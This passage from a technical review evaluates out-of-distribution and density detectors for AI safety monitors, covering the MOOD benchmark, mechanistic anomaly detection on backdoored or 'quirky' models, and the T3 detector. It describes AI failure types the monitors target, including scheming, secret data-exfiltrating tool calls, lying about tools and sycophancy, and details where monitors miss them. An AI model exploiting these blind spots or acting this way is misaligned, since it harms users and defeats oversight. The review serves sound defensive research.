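| Detector | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Energy score | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 90.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Kernel principal components | 91.0% | 88.9% |

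Changing the network moves Mahalanobis distance from last place to first. Detectors' scores also vary between image collections, which the averages don't show. With the ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance reached 97.1% on textures but only 75.8% on one set of scenes, where the energy score reached 82.9%. Even kernel principal components, the best detector for that network, accepted 38% of the OOD images when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

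### Near and far shifts

OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that fixes the datasets and scoring rules for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. It divides OOD data into near shifts, which resemble the training classes, and far shifts, which differ more from them (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*).

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines two density scores to try to cover both. It adds the logarithm of a nearest-neighbour score on scaled embeddings to the logarithm of a Gaussian density. The Gaussian models the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer of the network, which restore some of the information about size that scaling removes.

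The table shows their average AUROCs. ODIN is a version of the maximum class probability that adjusts the temperature and slightly alters the input.

| Familiar data | Shift | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 77.5% | 58.6% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 81.9% | 67.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 79.8% | 55.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
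| CIFAR-100 | Far | 78.5% | 72.7% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 73.2% | 68.3% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Far | 94.4% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

COMBOOD has the highest average in five of the six rows, but on near shifts from CIFAR-100 it does worse than nearest-neighbour distance alone and slightly worse than ODIN. The paper's claim that COMBOOD outperforms earlier methods on both near and far shifts is therefore too broad.

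Far shifts aren't always easy to detect either. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the Gaussian part of COMBOOD reached 98.8% on house numbers but only 60.4% on handwritten digits. Adding the nearest-neighbour score raised the result on handwritten digits to 77.7%, still below the 82.4% from nearest-neighbour distance alone. Adding two scores with equal weight can therefore work less well than using the stronger one by itself.

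Detectors that compare images with text also perform worse on near-shift images than on far-shift ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on textures for one such detector, with ImageNet as the familiar data. On NINCO, a near-shift collection, the detector reaches 84.2% and accepts 61% of the OOD images when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Researchers checked NINCO by hand because some older test collections contained many images of objects from the ImageNet classes, which a detector should not flag as OOD.

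*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) argues that scale is part of the problem, because features that describe how a whole dataset differs from remote images can miss small differences within a class. It also argues that a single score usually does better on either near shifts or far shifts by doing worse on the other, so it supplements existing scores with a signal about the structure within each class. A developer who expects new harms to resemble ordinary conversations should give more weight to near-shift results.

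### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't repair a detector that measures unusual features or uncertain labels instead of where an input came from. To illustrate the first problem, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. To measure more generally how much information embeddings contain, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD embeddings, an advantage no real detector has. Even with a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects from outside the ImageNet classes.

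That shortfall is better read as an estimate of how little the embedding helps a detector. Li and colleagues call it irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would find, and Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors both have curved boundaries.

Probability-based detectors struggle instead with the many ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have several defensible labels. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar data, the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. Conversely, classifiers were often as confident about pictures of stripes, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

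The usual remedies help less than they seem to. Models in an ensemble disagree less as training data accumulate, because the plausible models converge, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most new kinds of object, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of familiar objects. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an explicit "other" class, recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did not recognise hamsters and mice as such.

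The critique also applies to densities, because the best density model need not be the best detector. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Thresholding the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, gives 92.1%, because its density falls as the input value rises.

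The example also shows why a developer might still prefer the true density. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the true density would again give 85.5%, but the wrong model would give 7.9%. The wrong model does better only when the developer guesses the right direction, and the developer has little basis for that guess when the harm is unknown.

A further objection is that density scores depend on the level of detail being modelled. Li and colleagues imagine training data with equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model of breed frequencies makes each dog about 100 times as unusual as each cat, even though a developer looking for other animals would consider both ordinary. Similarly, safe conversations about a rare hobby can be less common in the training data than a frequent type of harm.

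Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to part of the critique but presents his work as complementary rather than as a rebuttal. He found that some apparent failures are faults in the test. In one test, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5% and nearest-neighbour distance 63.4%, but the supposedly new class, office memos, was still in the detectors' reference data. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the scores rose to 93.7% and 92.4%.

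His corrected experiments still support Li and colleagues' main point. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with labelled examples of the new class reached AUROCs between 87% and 100% on features that describe how the network responds to small disruptions. No detector without those labels matched it. One independent researcher wrote the preprint, but it covers seven datasets and three types of network.

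### Results on text

There is less evidence on text, and it is less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared four detectors based on class probabilities or logits, each set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The detectors also accepted 95% to 96% of new sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than chance. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text.

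The caption pairs are weaker evidence of failure than the question pairs, which come from a different task. The caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so the classifier may handle them correctly, and a developer might not want to flag them. The experiment did not test density scores, so neither result shows how well they perform.

Balachandran tested density scores on text, using a language model trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic. When he left out posts about Mac hardware and treated them as the new class, every detector without examples of that class scored between 51% and 60%. A classifier with labelled examples reached 88.2%. The Mac posts were probably hard to detect because they resembled posts on the other computing topics, and detectors could miss a new harm in the same way if it resembled safe conversations.

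### Choosing a detector from a ranking

The same detector can score very differently across studies, so its name is a poor guide to how well it will work. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as the OOD data, Erdil and colleagues report 96.7% for Mahalanobis distance, while Rajasekaran and colleagues list 58.1%. The two figures come from different trained networks and different tuning procedures. Rajasekaran and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of three detectors on three familiar datasets and seven OOD ones, in which no detector was consistently best.

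Tuning can give detectors an advantage on benchmarks that they would not have in real use. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most methods were developed on natural images, and it searches for new settings on each benchmark to make the comparison fair. The search uses OOD validation examples where the benchmark supplies them. A developer can do the same for known harms, but has no examples of unknown ones to tune on.

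The rankings support using nearest-neighbour distance on scaled embeddings as a baseline, because it needs no example outliers and avoids the sharp drop in performance that Mahalanobis distance shows on some networks. But its best results come from images, and often from inputs very different from the training data, so it needs a new test before a developer chooses it for a language-model monitor. A developer can make that test harder and more relevant by leaving out one known category of harm at a time. The category has to be absent from the detector's reference data and from any training of the guard model that supplies the embeddings, or the test will only measure how well the system recognises a familiar harm.

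## Do density scores catch failures that a guard model was never trained on?

Adding a density score helps a guard model catch some unfamiliar failures, but hardly helps with the kinds the guard model alone misses almost completely. The main evidence comes from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), the benchmark by Feng and colleagues that contains the lie about the playlist.

### How MOOD makes a failure unfamiliar

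Off-the-shelf guard models are trained on such large safety datasets that researchers would struggle to find a type of failure that the data doesn't cover. If they found one, developers would probably add it to the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on data that leaves out seven known types of failure.

The restricted set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to AI assistants. A language model generated the answers to target a given level of harm. A second model rated the harm, and this rating determined whether a conversation was labelled safe or unsafe. The guard models start from pretrained language models, whose training text probably described most of the seven failures. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as harm mainly from later training, so the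 failures are new relative to the labels even if they appeared in the pretraining text.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a trick such as a cipher or a fictional setting | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a function exists, or that a failed call succeeded | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
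| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans in its visible reasoning to harm the user without being noticed | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user far beyond ordinary encouragement | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour | 1,499 |

The first four types have unfamiliar prompts. The last three have ordinary prompts and unfamiliar answers.

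To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave a judge model a description of each type and asked it which sampled conversations matched. In each test set, between 92.8% and 100% matched. Most match rates in the training data were below 1%, but the judge matched 2.9% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of jailbreaks and 7.8% to that of controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to errors by the judge. However, the errors they publish are test conversations that the judge rejected, which don't show whether the matches in the training data were also errors.

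If the 7.8% were correct, the training set would contain about 6,600 examples of controlling behaviour. The guard model also catches this failure most often, so it is the least convincing of the seven as a test of unfamiliar harm. The rejected test conversations include a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs, labelled as extreme sycophancy, so a few of the "unsafe" test cases are harmless.

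### Combining two scores

At its threshold, each monitor flags 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22, so a recall near 1% is no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues add two density scores to the guard model. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's embedding from a single Gaussian fitted to the safe training conversations. The second is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads, it is

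exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

They train the language model on safe conversations, so a text unlike them should have a higher perplexity. Perplexity is thus based on an estimated probability of the text itself, corrected for length, with no embedding in between. The combined score is a weighted sum,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They choose the largest weight λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% threshold. This rule uses no examples of the seven unfamiliar failures, so a developer could apply it to harms nobody has seen yet.

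A weighted sum is stricter than flagging a conversation when either score is high. With λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 8, a conversation with a guard score of 0 is flagged if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 80, but one with a guard score of −5 needs a distance above 130. Distances in MOOD are typically 50 to 100, so a very low guard score can keep an unsafe conversation from being flagged even when its distance is high.

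### Results for the seven failures

The table gives the recall of each monitor. All of them use Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, as their base. The ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models.

| Failure | Guard alone | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
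| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
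| Average without familiar harms | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar harms, which raises each average by six to eight percentage points. The last row excludes those harms. The improvement from adding both detectors is then 7.9 points instead of 6.9, but the monitor still misses about three in five unfamiliar failures.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the four types that the guard model already catches at least a third of the time. With both detectors, recall on missing tools and insecure code is below the 1% expected by chance. Adding Mahalanobis distance alone does better, but still catches only 2.7% of the missing-tools cases, which include the lie about the playlist. No method that Feng and colleagues tested reached 20% recall on either kind of function-call deception or on insecure code, at any model size.

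The ensemble does worse than a single guard model because its five members give highly correlated scores.

Feng and colleagues don't report results for perplexity or Mahalanobis distance alone. The only OOD detector they tested by itself is an instruction-tuned model that rates its own uncertainty about a conversation, and its published average was 10.3% on Gemma 2 9B. So it is unclear how many of the function-call lies a density score would find if the guard model couldn't override it.

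The benefit also depends on the threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises the published average only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%. Doubling the guard model's allowed false positive rate from 1% to 2% therefore helps about as much as adding Mahalanobis distance at 1%. The appendix that compares thresholds also reports slightly lower results at 1% than the main table, with 43.1% instead of 44.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% instead of 45.7% for both detectors. Feng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

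### The safe–unsafe axis

To find out when Mahalanobis distance helps, Feng and colleagues looked at the main directions in which their largest guard model's activations vary. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and the detector uses those from the last layer as its embedding. The model was based on Qwen2.5 32B, and they used 200 conversations from each test set. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers also fell along this line, but function-call deception and insecure code lay further from it.

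Feng and colleagues say that Mahalanobis distance improves recall most for the failures furthest from the line. This is true of relative improvement, which is infinite for insecure code because the guard model alone catches none. In absolute terms, recall on this model rises by only 3.2 points for insecure code, compared with 22.2 for jailbreaks. Being off the line is evidently not enough to put most insecure-code conversations above the threshold.

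Feng and colleagues suggest that the network may discard distinctions that don't matter for its training data, which is the feature collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues described. Density scores did worse with embeddings from the original pretrained model, even though that model hasn't yet learned to concentrate on the safety labels. With the last token's activations, the published average was 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone, and recall on insecure code was zero. The pretrained activations may contain the relevant information, but a Gaussian fitted to them gives it too little weight.

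Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens gave only 39.3%. Of the six combinations of model and summary that Feng and colleagues compared, only the guard model's last token improved the average by more than two points. Each token's activations in these models depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole conversation, and the guard model's training optimises its activations for the safety decision. They report this comparison only as recall on the test failures, so the 44.8% may be somewhat optimistic.

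### Why averaging weakens perplexity

Perplexity works better on sycophancy than on function-call deception because flattery affects many words, while a false claim may affect only a few. Suppose the tokens in a safe 200-token conversation have an average surprise (−log p) of 1.5. If ten tokens instead have a surprise of 6, the average rises only to about 1.7. If half of the tokens have a surprise of 3, it rises to 2.25, even though no single token is especially surprising.

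In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza. The only available function calculates mortgage payments, and the assistant calls it with a loan of 50,000. Very few tokens in this conversation have high perplexity, although the call makes no sense as a response. Function calls also have a very regular format, which may be why adding perplexity lowers recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 0.1%.

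Scoring only the most surprising passage would reduce the dilution, but ordinary conversations also contain names, numbers and spelling mistakes that a language model can't predict, so a monitor that used this score would need a higher threshold. MOOD doesn't test such a monitor.

### Bigger models

Feng and colleagues trained monitors on models of three sizes from each of two families. The table gives their published averages, which include harms seen in training.

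| Base model | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

The paper claims that adding OOD detection helps more than making the guard model 20 times larger. This holds for Qwen, where the smallest model with both detectors reaches 36.7% and the largest guard model alone reaches 36.0%, but not for Gemma, where the corresponding figures are 34.8% and 40.4%.

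The Gemma results also undermine the prediction that monitors will keep improving with size. Recall with both detectors falls by about five points from the 9B model to the 27B one. Feng and colleagues suspect the 27B model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. But the 27B guard model alone is slightly better than the 9B one, and the loss is mostly in the benefit of adding the detectors.

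The rule for choosing λ could be another cause. It allows no loss of recall on the 784 familiar unsafe conversations, so a single extra miss can rule out a larger weight. With both detectors, the 27B monitor's results are within about two points of the guard model's own results on every type of failure, as they would be if λ were very small.

### Training on more kinds of harm

A developer could instead train the guard model on more varied examples of harm and hope that it generalises. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failure types to the training set and measuring recall on the seventh. They compared this model with six separate guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of the six types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of these six models flagged it. If the single model catches more, the variety must be helping, beyond any resemblance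 between particular types.

| Failure left out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

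Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures, such as scheming, but not reliably. Their comparison probably understates the benefit of variety, because the six separate guard models are each allowed to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, and so could flag up to 6% together, while the single model is limited to 1%.

The single model's recall averages 51.8% over the seven types, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. For all six base models, training on the other six failures gives a higher average than any tested combination with an OOD detector. Some of this advantage comes from similar failures in the training data. Adding only hidden tool calls to the training data raises recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

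Density scores are still useful because they need no examples of the new harms, while the guard model needs thousands. But a developer with limited time should probably collect more kinds of labelled harm first. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether an OOD detector still helps a guard model trained on the more varied data, which is the situation closest to a real product.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

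MOOD also tests unfamiliar but harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance caught only 2.7% of the missing-tools cases, so it responds far more strongly to a change of language than to deception.

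If 1% of a million daily conversations were in Swahili, this monitor would raise about 9,800 false alarms on them, nearly as many as on all the other safe conversations combined. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's reference data reduced the false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the published average recall stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples can have such a large effect because a Gaussian treats them as evidence of how far safe data spread in a particular direction. Let q be the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical Swahili conversation before the addition, and ε the share of Swahili examples in the reference data afterwards. If the Swahili embeddings lie close together and the overall mean hardly moves, the new squared distance is

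q / (1 + εq).

Suppose the distance was 100, so q is 10,000, and the developer adds 20 examples to 40,000 others. Then ε is about 0.0005, and the distance falls to about 41. The new distance would be at most 45, however far away the Swahili conversations had been. Some individual conversations would still exceed the threshold because they differ from one another in other ways.

The same change could make the monitor miss real harm. A harmful conversation in Swahili also becomes less distant, because part of its distance came from the language. Before the addition, the monitor would probably have flagged most harmful Swahili conversations simply for being in Swahili. Afterwards it has to rely much more on the guard model, which might not recognise harm in that language at all. The guard model's perfect record on harmless Swahili doesn't show that it can, because a model that never flagged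 anything in Swahili would have the same record.

MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the unchanged average recall doesn't show how adding the 20 safe Swahili conversations affects recall on harmful ones in that language. Feng and colleagues could test this by translating their familiar unsafe conversations into Swahili too and measuring recall on them before and after adding the safe ones.

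A Mahalanobis distance is the same on opposite sides of the mean, so adding the 20 examples also lowers the scores of inputs that differ from the training data in the opposite way. In a Parzen estimate, new examples raise the density mainly within a few bandwidths of themselves. With a narrow kernel, adding them would hide fewer harmful inputs, but it would probably also clear far fewer of the harmless conversations.

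### Models with a hidden quirk

MOOD checks whether a conversation looks unusual, while a related line of research, mechanistic anomaly detection, checks whether a model is producing its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models answer as well as they can when the name is from one group, represented by "Alice", and use a faulty rule of thumb when it is from another, represented by "Bob".

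The detectors learned only from the models' activations on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". Using many names made detection harder on most tasks. The table shows average AUROCs.

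| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Density from a normalizing flow | Not reported | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | Not reported | 73.7% |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. When Johnston and colleagues combined all the layers of Llama, Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups perfectly for addition. For questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, the AUROCs were 49% and 54%, close to chance, although the model had learned the quirk on both. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, concludes in *mad research update 2* that models could develop practically important anomalies that its methods don't reliably detect.

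Sometimes the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. On both models, Mahalanobis distance separated the groups slightly better in those cases than when the answers differed, with AUROCs of 82.8% and 79.0% respectively on Mistral. The detector was therefore responding to the unusual mode of operation or to something else about the Bob-like prompts, and not specifically to wrong answers. This is useful for a monitor if the unusual mode is dangerous, but the monitor can also raise an alarm when the answer is correct.

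Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not rely on activations because an attacker can craft harmful inputs that keep the activations normal. Instead, they make many slight changes to the model's weights and record how the loss, a measure of error, changes on trusted examples. They do the same for the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the model handles the input in the normal way, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests something unusual.

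The method reached AUROCs of at least 98% on language models with several kinds of backdoor, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It also worked when the attacker had disguised the activations. But a planted backdoor is easier to detect than an accidental failure, and Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on other kinds of failure as preliminary.

### The missing Parzen window

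Neither MOOD nor the experiments on quirky models include a Parzen window. MOOD tests a single Gaussian, and most newer detectors based on activations also use Gaussians. *TrajGuard* (2026), which follows a model's activations as it writes an answer, fits one mean and covariance to harmless prompts and another to harmful ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark called MAAD, on which Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven failure types. MOOD also has seven failure types, so the MAAD result may not be independent evidence.

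The closest relative of a Parzen classifier comes from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which studies models that accept images as well as text. One of its two detectors scores an input by

distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example − distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example.

A high score means the input is closer to the malicious examples. Like a Parzen classifier, the method compares how densely two classes are packed around an input, without assuming that either has a particular shape. A small trained network first compresses the embeddings, for example from 4,096 numbers to 256, because nearest-neighbour distances are unreliable with so many dimensions and so few examples.

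The comparison with malicious examples addresses the problem that MOOD found with Swahili. Detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake new harmless inputs for attacks, but they can still score very well on a benchmark. With only harmless training data, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 99.4% on one collection of attacks. However, the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as the training inputs, while the attacks came from other datasets, so the detector may have needed only to tell the datasets apart.

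Like a class probability, the subtraction discards how far the input is from both classes. The detector can therefore recognise new attacks that resemble old ones, but a harmful input that resembles neither class may look ambiguous rather than unfamiliar.

*TERM* (2026) plots the activations of a Llama model and finds jailbreaks spread over several regions. If safe conversations also form several clusters, a Parzen window could detect inputs between those clusters that a single Gaussian would miss. But the same plots show jailbreaks overlapping with harmless inputs, and no density estimate can separate the two where they truly overlap.

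Results on the quirky models are less encouraging. The local outlier factor also relies on local densities, yet its results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.97 with Mahalanobis distance's, so the two usually failed in the same cases. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the average activations for the two groups of names were very close. A Parzen window on the same activations would probably have the same limit.

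MOOD's public code and data make it feasible to test a Parzen estimate directly. The test would replace the Gaussian with a Parzen estimate on the same last-token activations and keep the 1% threshold and the rule for λ. The bandwidth would have to come from held-out safe conversations, because choosing it by recall on the seven failures would tune the detector to the same failures used to test it.

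## Can a model of safe text alone flag harm it has never seen?

A detector fitted only to safe text can flag unseen harm when the harmful text is written differently from the safe text, but it is much less reliable when they are written alike. The best-known detector of this kind has near-perfect published scores, though many of its tests compare instructions to an assistant with social media posts, so a detector could pass them just by recognising posts.

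### The case for modelling only safe text

A guard model learns from examples of known harms, but a known harm can get past it when reworded. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the guard model LlamaGuard-8B on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same prompts in three ways, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only what acceptable use looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. Its detector, T3, needs no harmful examples, so nobody has to guess what the next attack will look like. Safe examples are easy to collect, and T3 already reaches an AUROC of about 90% with 1,000 of them.

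The argument assumes that safe prompts occupy a compact region of embedding space and that harmful prompts fall outside it. Ganguly and colleagues reason that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language to work. This is plausible for a cipher, but a request for a plan to rob a charity can be written in ordinary English. People can also deliberately write harmful text that looks typical.

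### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 starts with m safe reference prompts (about 40,000), mostly from public collections of instructions for AI assistants. Three embedding models each convert every prompt into a unit-length vector. T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. It draws a ball around each new prompt in the same way, using the other new prompts. It then computes four measures for each embedding model.

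| Measure | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by km |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside the new prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 |

Precision and recall are T3's names for these measures, and they differ from the usual precision and recall of a detector.

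With three embedding models, each prompt has 12 numbers. To learn which values are normal, T3 uses half of the safe prompts as the reference set, then fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the 12 numbers of safe prompts. A new prompt gets a high novelty score if its 12 numbers are unusual. In a conference poster, Ganguly and colleagues also list kernel density estimation as an option for the fitting step. That would be an ordinary Parzen window in 12 dimensions, which needs far less data than one in 1,024.

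### The density measure is an adaptive window

T3 already contains a relative of the Parzen window. Let r_i be the distance from reference prompt x_i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The density measure at a new prompt y is

D(y) = (1/km) Σ 1(‖y − x_i‖ < r_i),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a sum of flat bumps, each with its own width. A proper density estimate would also divide each bump by its volume, so that wide bumps were lower:

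f(y) = (1/m) Σ 1(‖y − x_i‖ < r_i) / (V r_i^d),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. T3 leaves out this division, so its measure says little about how crowded a region is.

Suppose the safe examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 14 and 18, and k = 1. The balls around the first three examples have a radius of 1, and the balls around the others have a radius of 4. New inputs at 0.5 and 12 each fall inside two balls, so both have D = 2/6, although f is four times as high at 0.5 as at 12. An input at 5 is outside every ball and has D = 0.

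T3's density measure is therefore roughly constant wherever there are safe examples and lower elsewhere. Ganguly and colleagues prove that its average over safe prompts is 1/m, whatever their distribution. Because the measure is roughly constant, T3 is less likely to flag safe but rare conversations, such as those about an unusual hobby. But the balls around safe examples are largest where those examples are sparse, so a harmful prompt there is more likely to fall inside one.

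### The main results

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3, in the version with a one-class support vector machine, has false positive rates at 95% recall of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. They compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a small guard model they call the best baseline. But their own table contains stronger competitors, including PolyGuard, another guard model, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores toxicity.

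| Harmful texts | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| HatEval | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% | 4.1% |
| HASOC | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% | 18.6% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% | 16.7% |
| Civil Comments | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

On Davidson, T3's rate is an eighteenth of DuoGuard's but about a third of Perspective API's. On Civil Comments, Perspective API does better than T3. PolyGuard may also be at a disadvantage, because it expects a prompt and a response, and Ganguly and colleagues gave it the same invented refusal after every prompt.

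The results also depend heavily on the embeddings. With a 4-billion-parameter embedding model, T3's rate on OffensEval rises from 2.0% to 41.1%. T3 still beats the other OOD detectors in that comparison, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that T3 works well across embedding models.

### What the false positive rate counts

Ganguly and colleagues define their rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But their published numbers fit the opposite definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones.

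In a test of T3 with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, one version has a rate of 22.17%. This must be a share of the toxic prompts, because 133 out of 600 rounds to 22.17% and no whole number out of 1,500 does. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the rate of 4.35% is 2 out of the 46 attacks. The F1 scores in the first test also make sense only if the safe prompts are the positive class.

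If the other tables use the same calculation, the 2.0% on OffensEval means that T3 catches 98% of offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. This is still an excellent result on that test, but it does not show that T3 could catch 95% of the posts while flagging only 2% of safe prompts.

### Posts against instructions

In the OffensEval test, the safe examples are instructions and questions for an assistant, while the harmful ones are social-media posts. A detector that flagged every post, including friendly ones, would score extremely well. An obvious control would add inoffensive posts from the same social-media collections and count how many T3 flags, but Ganguly and colleagues take their safe test examples from the instruction collections instead.

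Their other tests show how much the form of the text could matter. The table gives AUROCs for a nearest-neighbour detector, DuoGuard and T3. The first two collections contain posts, and the others contain mostly the kinds of questions and requests people type to an assistant.

| Harmful texts | Nearest neighbour | DuoGuard | T3 |
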